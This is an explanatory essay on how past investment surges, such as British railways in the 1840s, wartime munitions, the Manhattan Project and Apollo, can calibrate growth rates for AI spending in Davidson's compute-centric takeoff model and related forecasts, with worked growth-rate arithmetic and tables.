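# Historical investment surges as a guide to how fast AI spending could grow

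## What is being calibrated, and how growth is measured

An investment surge is a run of years in which spending on one technology or project grows much faster than the economy. Examples include nineteenth-century railway building, electrification, the telecoms boom, the Manhattan Project, wartime munitions and the Apollo programme. Some models used to forecast AI progress include a number for how fast AI spending will grow once investors and governments take AI's potential seriously, and past surges are the main evidence for what that number should be.

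### Why a model needs a growth rate for spending

Tom Davidson built one such model while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures AI progress by the "effective compute" that goes into the largest training run, which is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

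A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Hardware quality is measured in FLOP per dollar, and software quality is how efficiently the training algorithms use each operation. If hardware and software quality each double and spending triples, effective compute rises twelvefold (2 × 2 × 3).

The model needs several assumptions about spending, because money also drives the other two terms, hardware and algorithms. Bio Anchors, the earlier forecasting report that Davidson built on, assumed that each would improve at a steady exponential rate. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that in his model both respond to research spending, which accelerates as human-level AI approaches. He therefore has to supply growth rates for spending on chips, hardware research and software research.

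Davidson uses the term "wake-up" for the point at which key actors (governments of powerful nations, militaries, leaders of large technology companies) recognise the economic and strategic value of advanced AI. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate a set fraction of the world's cognitive work. Investment then grows faster than before, and this new rate, the post-wake-up growth rate, is the quantity to be calibrated.

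The earlier trend in AI spending is a poor guide to the growth rate after wake-up, since wake-up means that the trend changes. The model also doesn't derive the rate from anything more basic, such as investors weighing costs against returns. Davidson calls its assumptions about investment before and after wake-up "hacky", and in the full *Takeoff speeds report* he describes his estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

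### Measuring a surge

In a hypothetical surge, spending over five successive years is $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion, $44 billion and $30 billion. Annual growth, the percentage change from one year to the next, is 100%, 100%, 10% and −32%. Peak growth is the fastest one-year rise, here 100%. Surge duration is the time from the start of fast growth to the year of highest spending, here the three years from $10 billion to $44 billion.

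Average growth from start to peak is the constant annual rate that would have carried spending from 10 to 44 in those three years:

(44 / 10)^(1/3) − 1 = 64% a year

The simple average of the three yearly figures is 70%, which is too high because growth compounds. At 70% a year, 10 would grow to 49 in three years.

Davidson states all his growth rates as instantaneous rates, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of one year's spending to the previous year's. If spending doubles in a year, the instantaneous rate is ln 2, or 69%. An instantaneous rate g equals an annual rate of e^g − 1, and an annual rate r equals an instantaneous rate of ln(1 + r). The two measures are nearly equal when growth is slow and differ more as it gets faster.

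| Instantaneous growth | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6.9 years |
| 22% | 25% | 3.2 years |
| 40% | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 69% | 100% | 1 year |
| 110% | 200% | 0.6 years |

It is easy to confuse instantaneous and annual growth rates, and doing so can lead to large errors. Spending that grows at an instantaneous rate of 69% is 32 times as large after five years, but a reader who takes the figure for an annual rate will expect it to be 14 times as large.

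Instantaneous rates are convenient because they can be added. The average rate for the invented surge is the mean of its yearly rates, (69 + 69 + 10) / 3 = 49%, which converts to 64% a year. Likewise, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of the terms in its equation. Suppose effective compute has to rise 10,000-fold, Davidson's best guess for the distance between AI that could readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2. If software and hardware each grow at an invented 30% and spending grows at 20%, the total is 80% and the rise takes about eleven and a half years. If spending grows at 60%, it takes under eight.

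### One surge, several defensible rates

A modeller who wants a single growth rate from the invented surge has at least four to choose from.

| Part of the surge used | Annual growth | Instantaneous growth | Multiple after five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest single year | 100% | 69% | 32 |
| First year to peak | 64% | 49% | 12 |
| Second year to peak | 48% | 39% | 7 |
| First year to last | 32% | 27% | 4 |

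Each of these measures is defensible. Peak growth suits someone who wants to know how fast an industry can expand when funding is not a constraint. Measuring from the second year makes sense if the first doubling looks like noise in a small budget, and historians often disagree about the year a boom began. The average over all five years includes the fall, which is appropriate if the forecast period is long enough to contain a bust.

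For a model like Davidson's, which applies one growth rate until spending hits a ceiling, the average growth rate from start to peak seems the closest match. But that rate has to be reported with the length of the surge. The invented surge multiplied spending by 4.4 and then stopped. Continuing its 64% annual growth for ten years would multiply spending by about 140, which nothing in the example supports.

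All of these measures describe annual spending, but developers train AI on an accumulated stock of chips and draw on an accumulated stock of research, and growth in these stocks lags growth in spending. In Davidson's illustration, when annual spending on hardware research switches from 5% growth to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10%. A surge in annual spending can therefore be well under way, or even over, before the stock grows nearly as fast as spending did.

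### The size of the base

A growth rate doesn't show how large the spending was to begin with, so it helps to look at share of GDP, which is a year's spending divided by that year's national output. If the economy around the invented surge produces a constant $1 trillion a year, the shares are 1%, 2%, 4%, 4.4% and 3%. The first two rises are both 100% as growth rates, but the first adds one percentage point of GDP in a year and the second adds two. Percentage points added per year come closer to measuring the strain, because they represent workers, materials and power that the rest of the economy was using for something else.

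Measuring spending as a share of GDP also adjusts for inflation and general economic growth. If spending grows at an instantaneous rate of 22% and nominal GDP at 5%, the share grows at 17%. A Victorian railway boom can therefore be compared with a modern data-centre boom without a price index that covers both periods.

Doubling spending from 0.01% of GDP is far easier than doubling it from 2%. In a $30 trillion economy, doubling from 0.01% takes an extra $3 billion, which a few rich companies could provide, while doubling from 2% takes an extra $600 billion. Spending that starts lower also has more room to grow. If a country will put at most, say, 10% of GDP into one technology, spending that doubles every year takes ten years to reach that limit from 0.01% and a little over two from 2%.

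Davidson allows for this in his simulations by making fast investment growth more likely when advanced AI turns out to be cheap to train, because spending would then start from a lower base. He also notes that the United States' unusually fast growth in munitions during the Second World War began from a much smaller share of GDP than other countries'. A very high growth rate from a tiny programme may be a poor guide to growth in an industry that already absorbs a noticeable share of national output.

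### Price and quantity

Spending is price times quantity, so it can rise because buyers buy more units or because they pay more for each. If spending on chips doubles while the price of a given chip rises by half, buyers get only a third more chips (2 / 1.5 = 1.33).

For AI, the calculation depends on this distinction. Suppose that higher demand doubles the price of every chip while factories produce no more than before. Spending doubles, FLOP per dollar halves, and effective compute stays the same. A modeller who combines the doubled spending with a FLOP-per-dollar trend from before the price rise will overestimate the growth in effective compute.

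In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats global dollars on FLOP as roughly the number of chips in the world, ignoring the price rises he expects from growing demand. He does this because he thinks that after wake-up, the world will be short of chip-making capacity rather than willingness to pay. He therefore needs historical figures for output, and can use revenue only where prices held steady. He checks this for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, by pointing out that its capital expenditure was growing fast alongside its sales. A firm that is building plants is presumably not just raising prices. The check is helpful but partial, because capital expenditure is also measured in money and equipment prices can rise too.

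In research, too, a sudden increase in funding can bid up the salaries of existing researchers long before universities and firms have trained new ones. Davidson therefore tries to forecast research inputs adjusted for quality, and doubts that hardware research could productively absorb a quick doubling of its budget.

### Reference classes and their standard problem

Using growth rates from past investment surges to forecast AI spending is a case of reference-class forecasting, which predicts an outcome from the outcomes of similar cases. The idea comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), who distinguished in *Intuitive Prediction* between singular information, about the case itself, and distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For someone forecasting a new novel's sales, the plot and author are singular information, and the sales of other novels are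 distributional. People rely mostly on singular information, even when they have little of it. This is one reason writers and engineers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after many have run late. To correct for this, Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take.

In their five-step procedure, the forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes within it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates predict results, and then moves the estimate towards the class average. The adjustment is larger when predictability is lower. Suppose that past surges averaged 30% a year and the intuitive estimate for AI is 90%. In the simplest linear version, with predictability at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected forecast is 30 + 0.2 × (90 − 30) = 42%.

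*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented the first practical application of reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg helped to develop and the American Planning Association had endorsed in 2005. The application was to the costs of large transport projects, where forecasts err through optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) summarizes the method in three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes a probability distribution for the quantity of interest, and compares the new project with that distribution.

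A planner estimating the cost of an ordinary railway line can easily find a reference class, but other cases are harder. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that identifying the right class "involves both art and science", and that getting good cases with valid data is the most time-consuming part of the work. For AI spending, there are perhaps half a dozen well-documented surges, too few to give a meaningful distribution. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions are essentially unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia, and that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant distributional data.

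They did offer a partial solution, which is to predict a different quantity. Percentage cost overruns can be compared quite well across development projects in different technologies, even though the costs themselves can't be usefully compared. Similarly, growth rates and shares of GDP put investment in railways and chips in common units, though they don't make the causes of growth alike.

Even with plentiful data, what philosophers call the reference-class problem would remain. As Hájek (2007) describes it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, one can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens in a class. Hájek argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations face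 variants of it too, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by treating probability as a degree of belief.

AI spending is a private infrastructure boom, the spread of a general-purpose technology, an expansion of the semiconductor industry and, if governments take it over, possibly a crash programme, meaning a state project funded to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. Each description suggests a different base rate, and averaging these rates does not obviously help. If private booms grew at 30% a year and crash programmes at 200%, the midpoint of 115% would describe neither. The members of a narrow class are more alike, but there are fewer of them. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same trade-off in choosing between novels by one author and novels in general. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for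 someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, and the growth of AI spending after wake-up is an individual case.

Railways and Apollo are on the list of historical surges because spending on them soared. A technology that governments and investors recognised as valuable but funded at a modest pace would not be on it. The list therefore shows how fast spending grows when it takes off, whereas Davidson's parameter is how fast spending grows once people have recognised what the technology is worth. If recognition sometimes leads to slow growth, an estimate based on the famous cases will be too high.

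## How AI forecasters have used historical spending

A forecaster can take two numbers from a past investment surge. The share of national output that spending reached at its peak suggests how large AI spending could become, and the growth rate on the way to that peak suggests how quickly it could get there. The two are easy to confuse because the same few projects tend to supply both. But Apollo, for example, might be a good guide to what a government will pay for a technology it badly wants and still be a poor guide to how fast chip makers can expand.

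Several forecasters have used history to judge how large AI spending could get, and Davidson used it in section 4 of the *Takeoff speeds report* to estimate how fast that spending could grow.

### Davidson's four growth rates

Davidson thinks that AI well short of human level could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. But when he was writing, the market for AI chips was probably around $20 billion a year, and the whole semiconductor industry took in about $550 billion. After "wake-up", when investors recognize AI's economic potential, he expects spending to grow as fast as the world can build chip factories and train researchers. He therefore looks for historical cases where something grew about as fast as its suppliers could manage.

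The table shows his central estimates for growth after wake-up. He says he would be surprised by values outside the range in the last column.

| Spending on | Instantaneous growth | Annual growth | Plausible range (instantaneous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing worldwide | 22% | 25% | 10–40% |
| Largest training run, at first | 97% | 164% | none given |
| Hardware research | 17% | 19% | 8–35% |
| Software research | 25% | 28% | 15–40% |

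### Computing worldwide

Davidson uses four anchors to estimate how fast worldwide spending on computing could grow after wake-up. He takes a range of growth rates from each anchor, then judges what range it supports for that period.

| Anchor | Observed growth (instantaneous) | Range he takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| Revenue of TSMC | 14–29% | 15–30% |
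| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He considers semiconductor revenue the least informative of these because weak demand held it back, and demand would be much higher after wake-up. TSMC depends less on total demand because it can take customers from its rivals. It can also hire their experts, which the world as a whole can't do. Its workforce grew only 8% a year, so he doubts it could keep growing output by 30% a year for long.

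Munitions makers faced almost unlimited demand in wartime. Growth in most of the countries he looked at was 20–45%, although the United States reached 80% from a lower base. He lowers the figure for chips because the semiconductor supply chain is far more complicated, and because much of the wartime growth came from refitting existing factories, whereas a car plant can't be refitted to make cutting-edge chips.

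The last anchor is the time needed to build a chip factory, which estimates put at two to five years. If every existing factory could lend its expertise to one new factory over that time, the number of factories would double every two to five years, a continuous growth rate of 14% to 35% a year (ln 2 divided by 5 and by 2). Davidson considers this assumption aggressive.

He then drops semiconductor revenue and averages the midpoints of the other three ranges:

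(22.5 + 25 + 17.5) / 3 = 21.7%, or about 22%

The ranges are judgement calls, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Averaging the midpoints of the observed growth rates for the same three anchors gives 26%, and adding semiconductor revenue brings the average back to 23%. The choice of anchors matters more. Munitions are the only historical surge in the table, and the other three rows describe the chip industry. Section 4 doesn't use railways, telecoms or the Manhattan Project.

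The fast growth rates also come from periods much shorter than the one over which Davidson's model applies its rate. The semiconductor industry's 18% comes from 2018–20 and TSMC's 29% from 2019–21, but over roughly a decade they grew at 6% and 14%. If spending starts at the industry's $550 billion and grows at 22%, it takes 13 years to reach $10 trillion, where the model stops its growth. The long-run rates are also a poor guide, because they come from years when nobody was trying to expand at any cost. An ideal anchor would be an industry that grew as fast as it could for a decade, but the table doesn't contain one.

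Growth at the bottom of the plausible range of 10–40% a year would multiply spending by 2.7 over ten years, compared with 9 at the central estimate and 55 at the top. Davidson sets the upper limit at 40% because that would mean doubling chip production in under 21 months, which seems very quick to him given how complex the process is and how specialised its workers are.

He bases his limit on spending on labor's share of GDP rather than on a historical precedent. About 60% of GDP goes to wages, and AI might one day play a role similar to that of human workers, so he starts from 60% and cuts it to 10% of world output to allow for the other costs of running AI and the possibility that AI earns less than people do now. The draft gives 10% as the model's current assumption but uses 30% in the next sentence and in a later footnote, apparently left over from an earlier version. The discrepancy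 has little effect, because tripling the limit adds only five years of growth at 22%, and the model typically reaches human-level AI before spending gets to 10%.

### The largest training run

Spending on the largest training run can grow faster than spending on computing as a whole, because a developer can use a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson adds the two growth rates:

22% (computing worldwide) + 75% (share used in the largest run) = 97%

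To estimate the second term, he looks at 2012–18, when the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, an instantaneous rate of 210% a year. He subtracts 30% for cheaper computing and another 30% for growth in total spending, which leaves 150% for growth in the largest runs' share of that spending. He expects slower growth in future because splitting one training run across far more chips raises engineering problems that earlier developers didn't face.

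The draft gives two values for this slower rate. In the detailed discussion, Davidson guesses that the share will rise tenfold every two years or so, which is 110%, but his summary and final sum use 75%, or tenfold every three years. He very likely used 75% in the published version, where effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year at first, and by 0.4 once the share can rise no further. The difference of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year is an instantaneous rate of about 70%.

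This fast phase can't last. Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use at most about 10% of a year's worth of the world's computing, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than that, and he expected the gap to narrow to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. If the largest run's share of the world's computing then grew 75% a year, it would close the remaining gap in three to six years. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the world's computing, at 22% a year.

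Past investment booms can be evidence about the 22% but not the 75%, because moving existing chips into one project doesn't require anyone to build more of them. The right number to compare with the growth of railway spending is therefore the 22%, not Davidson's 97%.

### Research spending

Davidson relies more heavily on historical surges when he estimates growth in hardware research, where spending had recently been growing at only 4–5% a year. He draws mainly on the expansion of American research after the Second World War and the recent research budgets of fast-growing chip companies. ASML, in the table below, makes the machines that print chips. The last column shows how much spending rose in total.

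| Research spending | Period | Instantaneous growth | Total multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | 1950–62 | 15% | 6 |
| US civilian | 1950–66 | 17% | 15 |
| US space | 1954–66 | 36% | 75 |
| ASML | 2016–21 | 17% | 2.3 |
| Nvidia | 2016–21 | 19% | 2.6 |

Davidson also lists growth of 11% for all federal research from 1937 to 1953, a figure he calls "sketchy", and 2–10% for other research fields. TSMC's research budget grew at only 4–5% even as its sales and capital spending rose quickly. At the other extreme, the number of papers about covid-19 rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020. Davidson doubts that the new authors contributed nearly as much as established experts, but he takes the episode as a sign that scientists are willing to change fields when something important comes up.

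His central estimate of 17% is a little above most of these trends. He gives two reasons for going higher. If a developer is going to spend $1 trillion on computing for one training run, it would be worth spending $500 billion on research that doubled what the money buys, and the whole industry was spending about $70 billion. And many people in physics, finance and materials science could probably do useful work on chips. (He describes 17% as a doubling time of about 3.5 years, but at that instantaneous rate it is 4.1.)

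He uses space research as his upper limit on speed. He would be surprised by growth above 35%, because even space research didn't grow faster than that, and it started from a small base. This seems reasonable, since research spending that is already $70 billion should be harder to double than spending in a field that barely existed in 1954. But the limit rests on a single programme, which grew as fast as the US government chose to fund it. The government might have increased funding faster if it had expected trillions of dollars in revenue.

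Over a long enough period, the model's results depend more on how fast Cold War research budgets grew than on how fast wartime factories did. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar, so 17% growth in research leads to 5.2 × 17 = 88% growth in FLOP per dollar. An extra percentage point of growth in chip spending adds one point to the growth of effective compute, while an extra point in hardware research eventually adds five. He thinks growth in FLOP per dollar would take more than ten years to reach its new pace.

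Davidson bases his estimate for software research on a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu rather than on historical surges. The dissertation tracks the number of people publishing in three areas of machine learning. Adjusted for salaries and inflation, inputs to research grew at 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in natural language processing and 42% in work on graphs between 2012 and 2020. Davidson suspects that these figures are too high, partly because many new authors were junior, and settles on 25%. In his model, each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so 25% growth in research becomes 31% growth in efficiency.

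### What the estimates leave out

Davidson names several weaknesses in his wild guesses. One is that he treats spending on computing as a count of chips. He justifies this with the example of a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips in 2022, when Nvidia's data-centre business was selling about $10 billion a year. Manufacturers could not have produced that many chips that year at any price, so the buyer would have had to settle for hardware much less suited to AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* assigns all growth in spending to "more chips" and all growth in FLOP per dollar to "better chips". Davidson admits that this part of the framework feels "conceptually confused". Chip prices have probably risen as chips improved. If so, some past growth in spending came from quality, and 22% is slightly too high as a forecast of how fast production can expand.

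Another weakness makes the model too slow. It represents wake-up as a change in growth rate, but governments and companies might also raise their budgets all at once and then keep increasing them. Davidson worries about this mostly for hardware research. A sudden doubling of the budget would equal about four years of growth at 17% and shorten the delay before FLOP per dollar speeds up. To include such a jump, a modeller would need to measure the size of the first big increase in past surges, which an average growth rate doesn't show.

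In the model, human investment also eventually stops being the main driver of expansion. As AI automates more of the economy, it raises output and speeds up research directly. Davidson estimates that this effect becomes significant compared with rising human investment when AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks for research, and about 45% for spending on computing, though bottlenecks would raise both figures somewhat. Past surges are evidence only about the period before that, when people still drive most of the expansion.

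### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report uses a simpler spending path, with no wake-up. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*'s summary, spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years (28% instantaneous growth) until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows at 3%, roughly in line with the economy.

Bio Anchors also assumes that hardware and software each improve by about 28% a year. Effective compute therefore grows by 84% a year before spending reaches its limit and 59% a year afterwards. A 10,000-fold increase takes 11 years at the faster rate and about 15 at the slower one, so reaching the limit early would delay progress by a few years but not stop it.

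Cotra's 28% is higher than the 22% that Davidson expects in the long run, but Davidson's forecast is faster overall because it has an initial phase at 97% and a higher limit. If one training run can use 10% of the world's computing, and computing can take 10% of world output, then a single run can cost 1% of world output. Cotra's limit of 1% of US GDP is only about 0.25% of world output.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as measures of size

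In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell when a massive engineering project could achieve human-level AI. They used the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for such a project, and estimated that each cost about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, a share equal to around $80 billion a year in 2020. They contrasted these with scientific projects that lacked comparable strategic urgency. The Human Genome Project cost the equivalent of $400 million a year, the Large Hadron Collider about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion.

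The contrast helps in choosing a reference class, because it suggests that strategic stakes explain the size of these budgets better than scientific ambition does. Levin and Maas also mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like human-level AI. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, having misjudged how close the goal was. A list of famous surges leaves out cases like this, in which an agency believed a goal was within reach but spent modestly on it.

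Levin and Maas argue that money speeds up a project only after researchers have broken the problem into parts that many people can work on at once. In their example, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935. They describe a sprint to human-level AI as taking about three and a half years, like the Manhattan Project, or at most eight, like Apollo. These durations cover the whole effort and don't measure how quickly the budgets grew within it.

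In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Berg and Ho (2025) worked out what such shares of GDP would buy. They put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or $122 billion in the 2025 economy, and the Apollo-era peak at 0.8%, or $244 billion. The Apollo figure is double the one in Levin and Maas, probably because Berg and Ho count all of NASA's funding.

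Their calculation assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years. It goes as follows:

1. About 80% of the money buys hardware, and the rest covers other costs.
2. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second in the first year, and 30% more in each later year. Three years of spending are therefore worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 years at first-year prices.
3. The chips run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, with a doubling for the use of lower-precision arithmetic.

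The result is a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 6,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Spending at the Manhattan Project's share would buy half as much compute. Berg and Ho also estimated 3 × 10^29 FLOP by a second method, which assumes the government pools all the AI chips that US companies would buy on existing trends. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. They concluded that the United States could supply the necessary 7.4 gigawatts of power.

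This calculation uses history only to set the level of spending. Berg and Ho assume ample funding and political support from the outset, so the budget jumps to its peak in the first year and stays there. Suppose instead that spending is a third of the peak in the first year, two thirds in the second and the full amount in the third. The project then spends a third less money but gets only 28% less computing, because a larger share of the money goes on later, better chips. The estimate is therefore not very sensitive to how fast spending builds up, at least over three years. It is more sensitive to chip prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out the effect of so much extra demand on those prices, and a large rise would reduce the estimate in proportion.

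Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses a wider set of precedents. To argue that companies could build a trillion-dollar computing cluster, he cites British railways and the telecoms boom as well as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. This is again an argument about size, and the private booms strengthen it by showing that investors as well as governments have paid for very large projects. But the four cases differ too much in length and funding to suggest a common growth rate. Using newer data, Berg and Ho found that a data centre of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated.

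### Models in which investment responds to returns

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, generates part of the growth in investment internally by linking investment and automation in a loop. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks, and the gains from automation give people a reason to invest more and the resources to do it. The model also includes frictions that affect investment.

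This addresses one of the problems with Davidson's method, which takes the growth rate after wake-up as an input. Historical surges would still be useful for checking the output of a model like *GATE*. If simulated AI spending rose several times faster than spending in any past boom, a modeller would have to explain why AI is different or conclude that the model's frictions are too weak.

### Size and speed together

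If spending grows at a steady rate until it reaches a limit, the time it takes is

years = ln(limit / starting share) / growth rate of the share

The table below applies this to spending that starts at a hypothetical 0.1% of GDP. The growth rates are the bottom, middle and top of Davidson's range for computing worldwide, minus his assumed 3% annual economic growth.

| Limit | 7% growth | 19% growth | 37% growth |
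|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% of GDP (Manhattan Project) | 20 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 0.8% of GDP (NASA in the 1960s) | 30 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 10% of GDP (Davidson's limit) | 66 years | 24 years | 12 years |

Doubling the limit adds a fixed number of years to the time spending takes to reach it, a little under four at 19% growth, while halving the growth rate doubles that time. An error in the growth rate is therefore usually worse than an equally large percentage error in the limit when forecasting the date spending will reach a given level. The limit matters more for forecasting how high spending will eventually go.

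Peak spending on past projects is also weaker evidence about limits than it seems. The Manhattan Project shows that the United States was able and willing to spend 0.4% of its GDP on a weapon during a war, but not that it would have refused to spend 1%. Levin and Maas thought that a project on this scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector", and that only a few of the richest states could attempt it. By 2025, Berg and Ho were projecting that AI hardware in the United States would cost about $230 billion a year on existing commercial trends. That is around 0.75% of GDP, nearly NASA's share at its peak, without a national project. Once private companies are spending that much, past crash programmes are of little use for estimating the limit. Support for a higher limit has to come from larger surges, such as railways or war production, or from an argument about what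 AI is worth, like Davidson's argument from wages.

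## Railways in Britain and the United States

Railway building is the clearest case of private investors paying for a very large surge. In Britain in the 1840s, individuals put up practically all the money, whereas governments elsewhere, including in the United States, helped finance railways. Historians also have annual figures for British spending, which show how fast it grew as well as how large it became (Aschenbrenner used only the size).

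### How the British boom worked

Britain's first modern railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. In the mid-1830s Parliament authorised lines expected to cost about £50 million, but because of overruns, the ones that companies finished cost about £75 million. Share prices fell soon after the initial excitement, and most of the construction happened during a long depression, but by 1843 the new lines were paying respectable dividends. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the boom as a wildly speculative mania that made money for its investors. Because the sceptics of the 1830s had apparently been wrong, people who warned about the next mania had less credibility.

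Enthusiasm for railways returned in the autumn of 1843. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), the fullest account of the boom that followed, gives several reasons. Harvests were good, interest rates had fallen, and investors had recently lost money on most of the alternatives, such as banks and foreign ventures. Merchants and manufacturers in towns without a railway had also seen how railways benefited other towns.

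A British railway company needed an act of Parliament before it could build a line, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to submit their plans by the end of November, and committees examined them in the session from about February to the summer. In 1843, when Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, Parliament approved 91 more. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, before the number fell to 1,354 in 1847 and 371 in 1848.

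Investors could buy shares in new railways with very little cash. The buyer of a typical £20 share paid a deposit of £1. If Parliament approved the line, the company would ask for the other £19 in instalments, known as calls, during construction. Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, studied the effects of this system using the daily prices of every railway share on the London Stock Exchange from 1843 to 1850. At the end of 1845 the exchange listed 186 new railway companies, whose shareholders had promised £158 million and paid £15.6 million. The money paid was enough to build the lines of about 18 of these companies.

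The deposits also made the profits look much higher. People who received new shares in 1845 and sold them on the first day of trading made 107% on average, after subtracting the market's movement. If they had paid for the shares in full, the same price rise would have earned them 7% at most.

British railway share prices peaked in July or August 1845, depending on the index, and by October 1849 had fallen 64%. But construction spending kept growing until 1847. Work usually began about a year after Parliament approved a line and took several more years, so the many companies that won approval in the 1846 session still had most of their spending ahead of them.

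The companies could sue shareholders who failed to pay an instalment when it was called, or take back their shares and sell them. Campbell found that about four fifths of the money due came in within four months even when a share was worth less than the instalment, so that its owner would have been better off giving it up. When the share was worth more than the instalment, the figure was over 90%. Once a line was half built, its owners generally preferred finishing it for a small return to abandoning it and earning nothing.

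### Spending year by year

The economic historian B. R. Mitchell is the main source for British railway spending. The table below uses figures that Odlyzko took from Mitchell's later compilations. GDP and spending are in the prices of the time, and the growth rates and shares are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Annual growth | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
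| 1843 | 4.8 | −11% | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 4% | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 162% | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 129% | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 46% | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | −25% | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | −25% | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | −47% | 2.5% | 6,621 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | −24% | 1.8% | 6,890 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | −2% | 1.7% | 7,336 |

Peak growth was 162%, in 1845. From 1844 to the peak in 1847, spending rose almost ninefold:

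(43.9 / 5.0)^(1/3) − 1 = 106% a year

The instantaneous growth rate is 72%. The surge lasted three years, and five years after the peak, spending was less than a quarter of its peak level.

Railway investment also grew fast from a sizeable base. It was already 1% of GDP in 1844, and its share rose by another 2.7 percentage points in 1846 alone. In 1847 it made up half of all the investment in Odlyzko's table and equalled about three quarters of national government spending.

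The boom of the 1830s was slower and longer. Spending rose from £0.8 million in 1833 to £11.0 million in 1839, growing by an average of 55% a year and by 106% in the fastest year. Spending reached about 2% of GDP.

Writers on investment booms often repeat that British railway investment was about 7% of GDP in 1847, and the evidence supports the claim. The table shows investment of £43.9 million and GDP of £604 million, which gives 7.3%. Campbell quotes 6.7% from Mitchell's *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth* (1964). Odlyzko's separate figures show total capital invested in railways rising by £41.0 million in 1847, or 6.8% of GDP. The GDP figure is a modern reconstruction, and famine prices probably raised it that year, but using average GDP for 1844–50 instead gives only 7.8%.

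The growth rates are less certain. In Mitchell's 1964 estimates, the share of GDP grows by 18%, from 5.7% in 1846 to 6.7% in 1847, whereas in the table it grows by 41%. Total capital differs even more from the table. It rises by £10.0 million in 1844, £11.0 million in 1845 and £37.8 million in 1846, so that average growth from 1844 to 1847 is 60% a year rather than 106%. Perhaps these figures record when companies raised money instead of when they spent it. The spending series seems better for measuring a surge in spending, but the 106% figure is much less certain than the 7% figure.

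### Which year counts as recognition

A modeller who uses British railways as evidence for growth after wake-up has to decide when investors recognised what railways were worth. Several dates are plausible because construction lagged behind enthusiasm. The table shows how fast spending grew from each date until 1847, and over a fixed five-year period.

| Starting year | What happened | Annual growth to 1847 | Annual growth over five years |
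|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Promoters revive in the autumn | 74% | 47% |
| 1844 | Parliament approves 805 miles | 106% | 38% |
| 1845 | Share prices peak | 83% | 0% |
| 1846 | Approvals peak | 46% | −20% |

British railway spending grew almost sevenfold in the five years after 1843, but it was the same in 1850 as in 1845, at £13.1 million. The measured growth therefore depends on whether recognition is dated to 1843 or to the height of the excitement in 1845.

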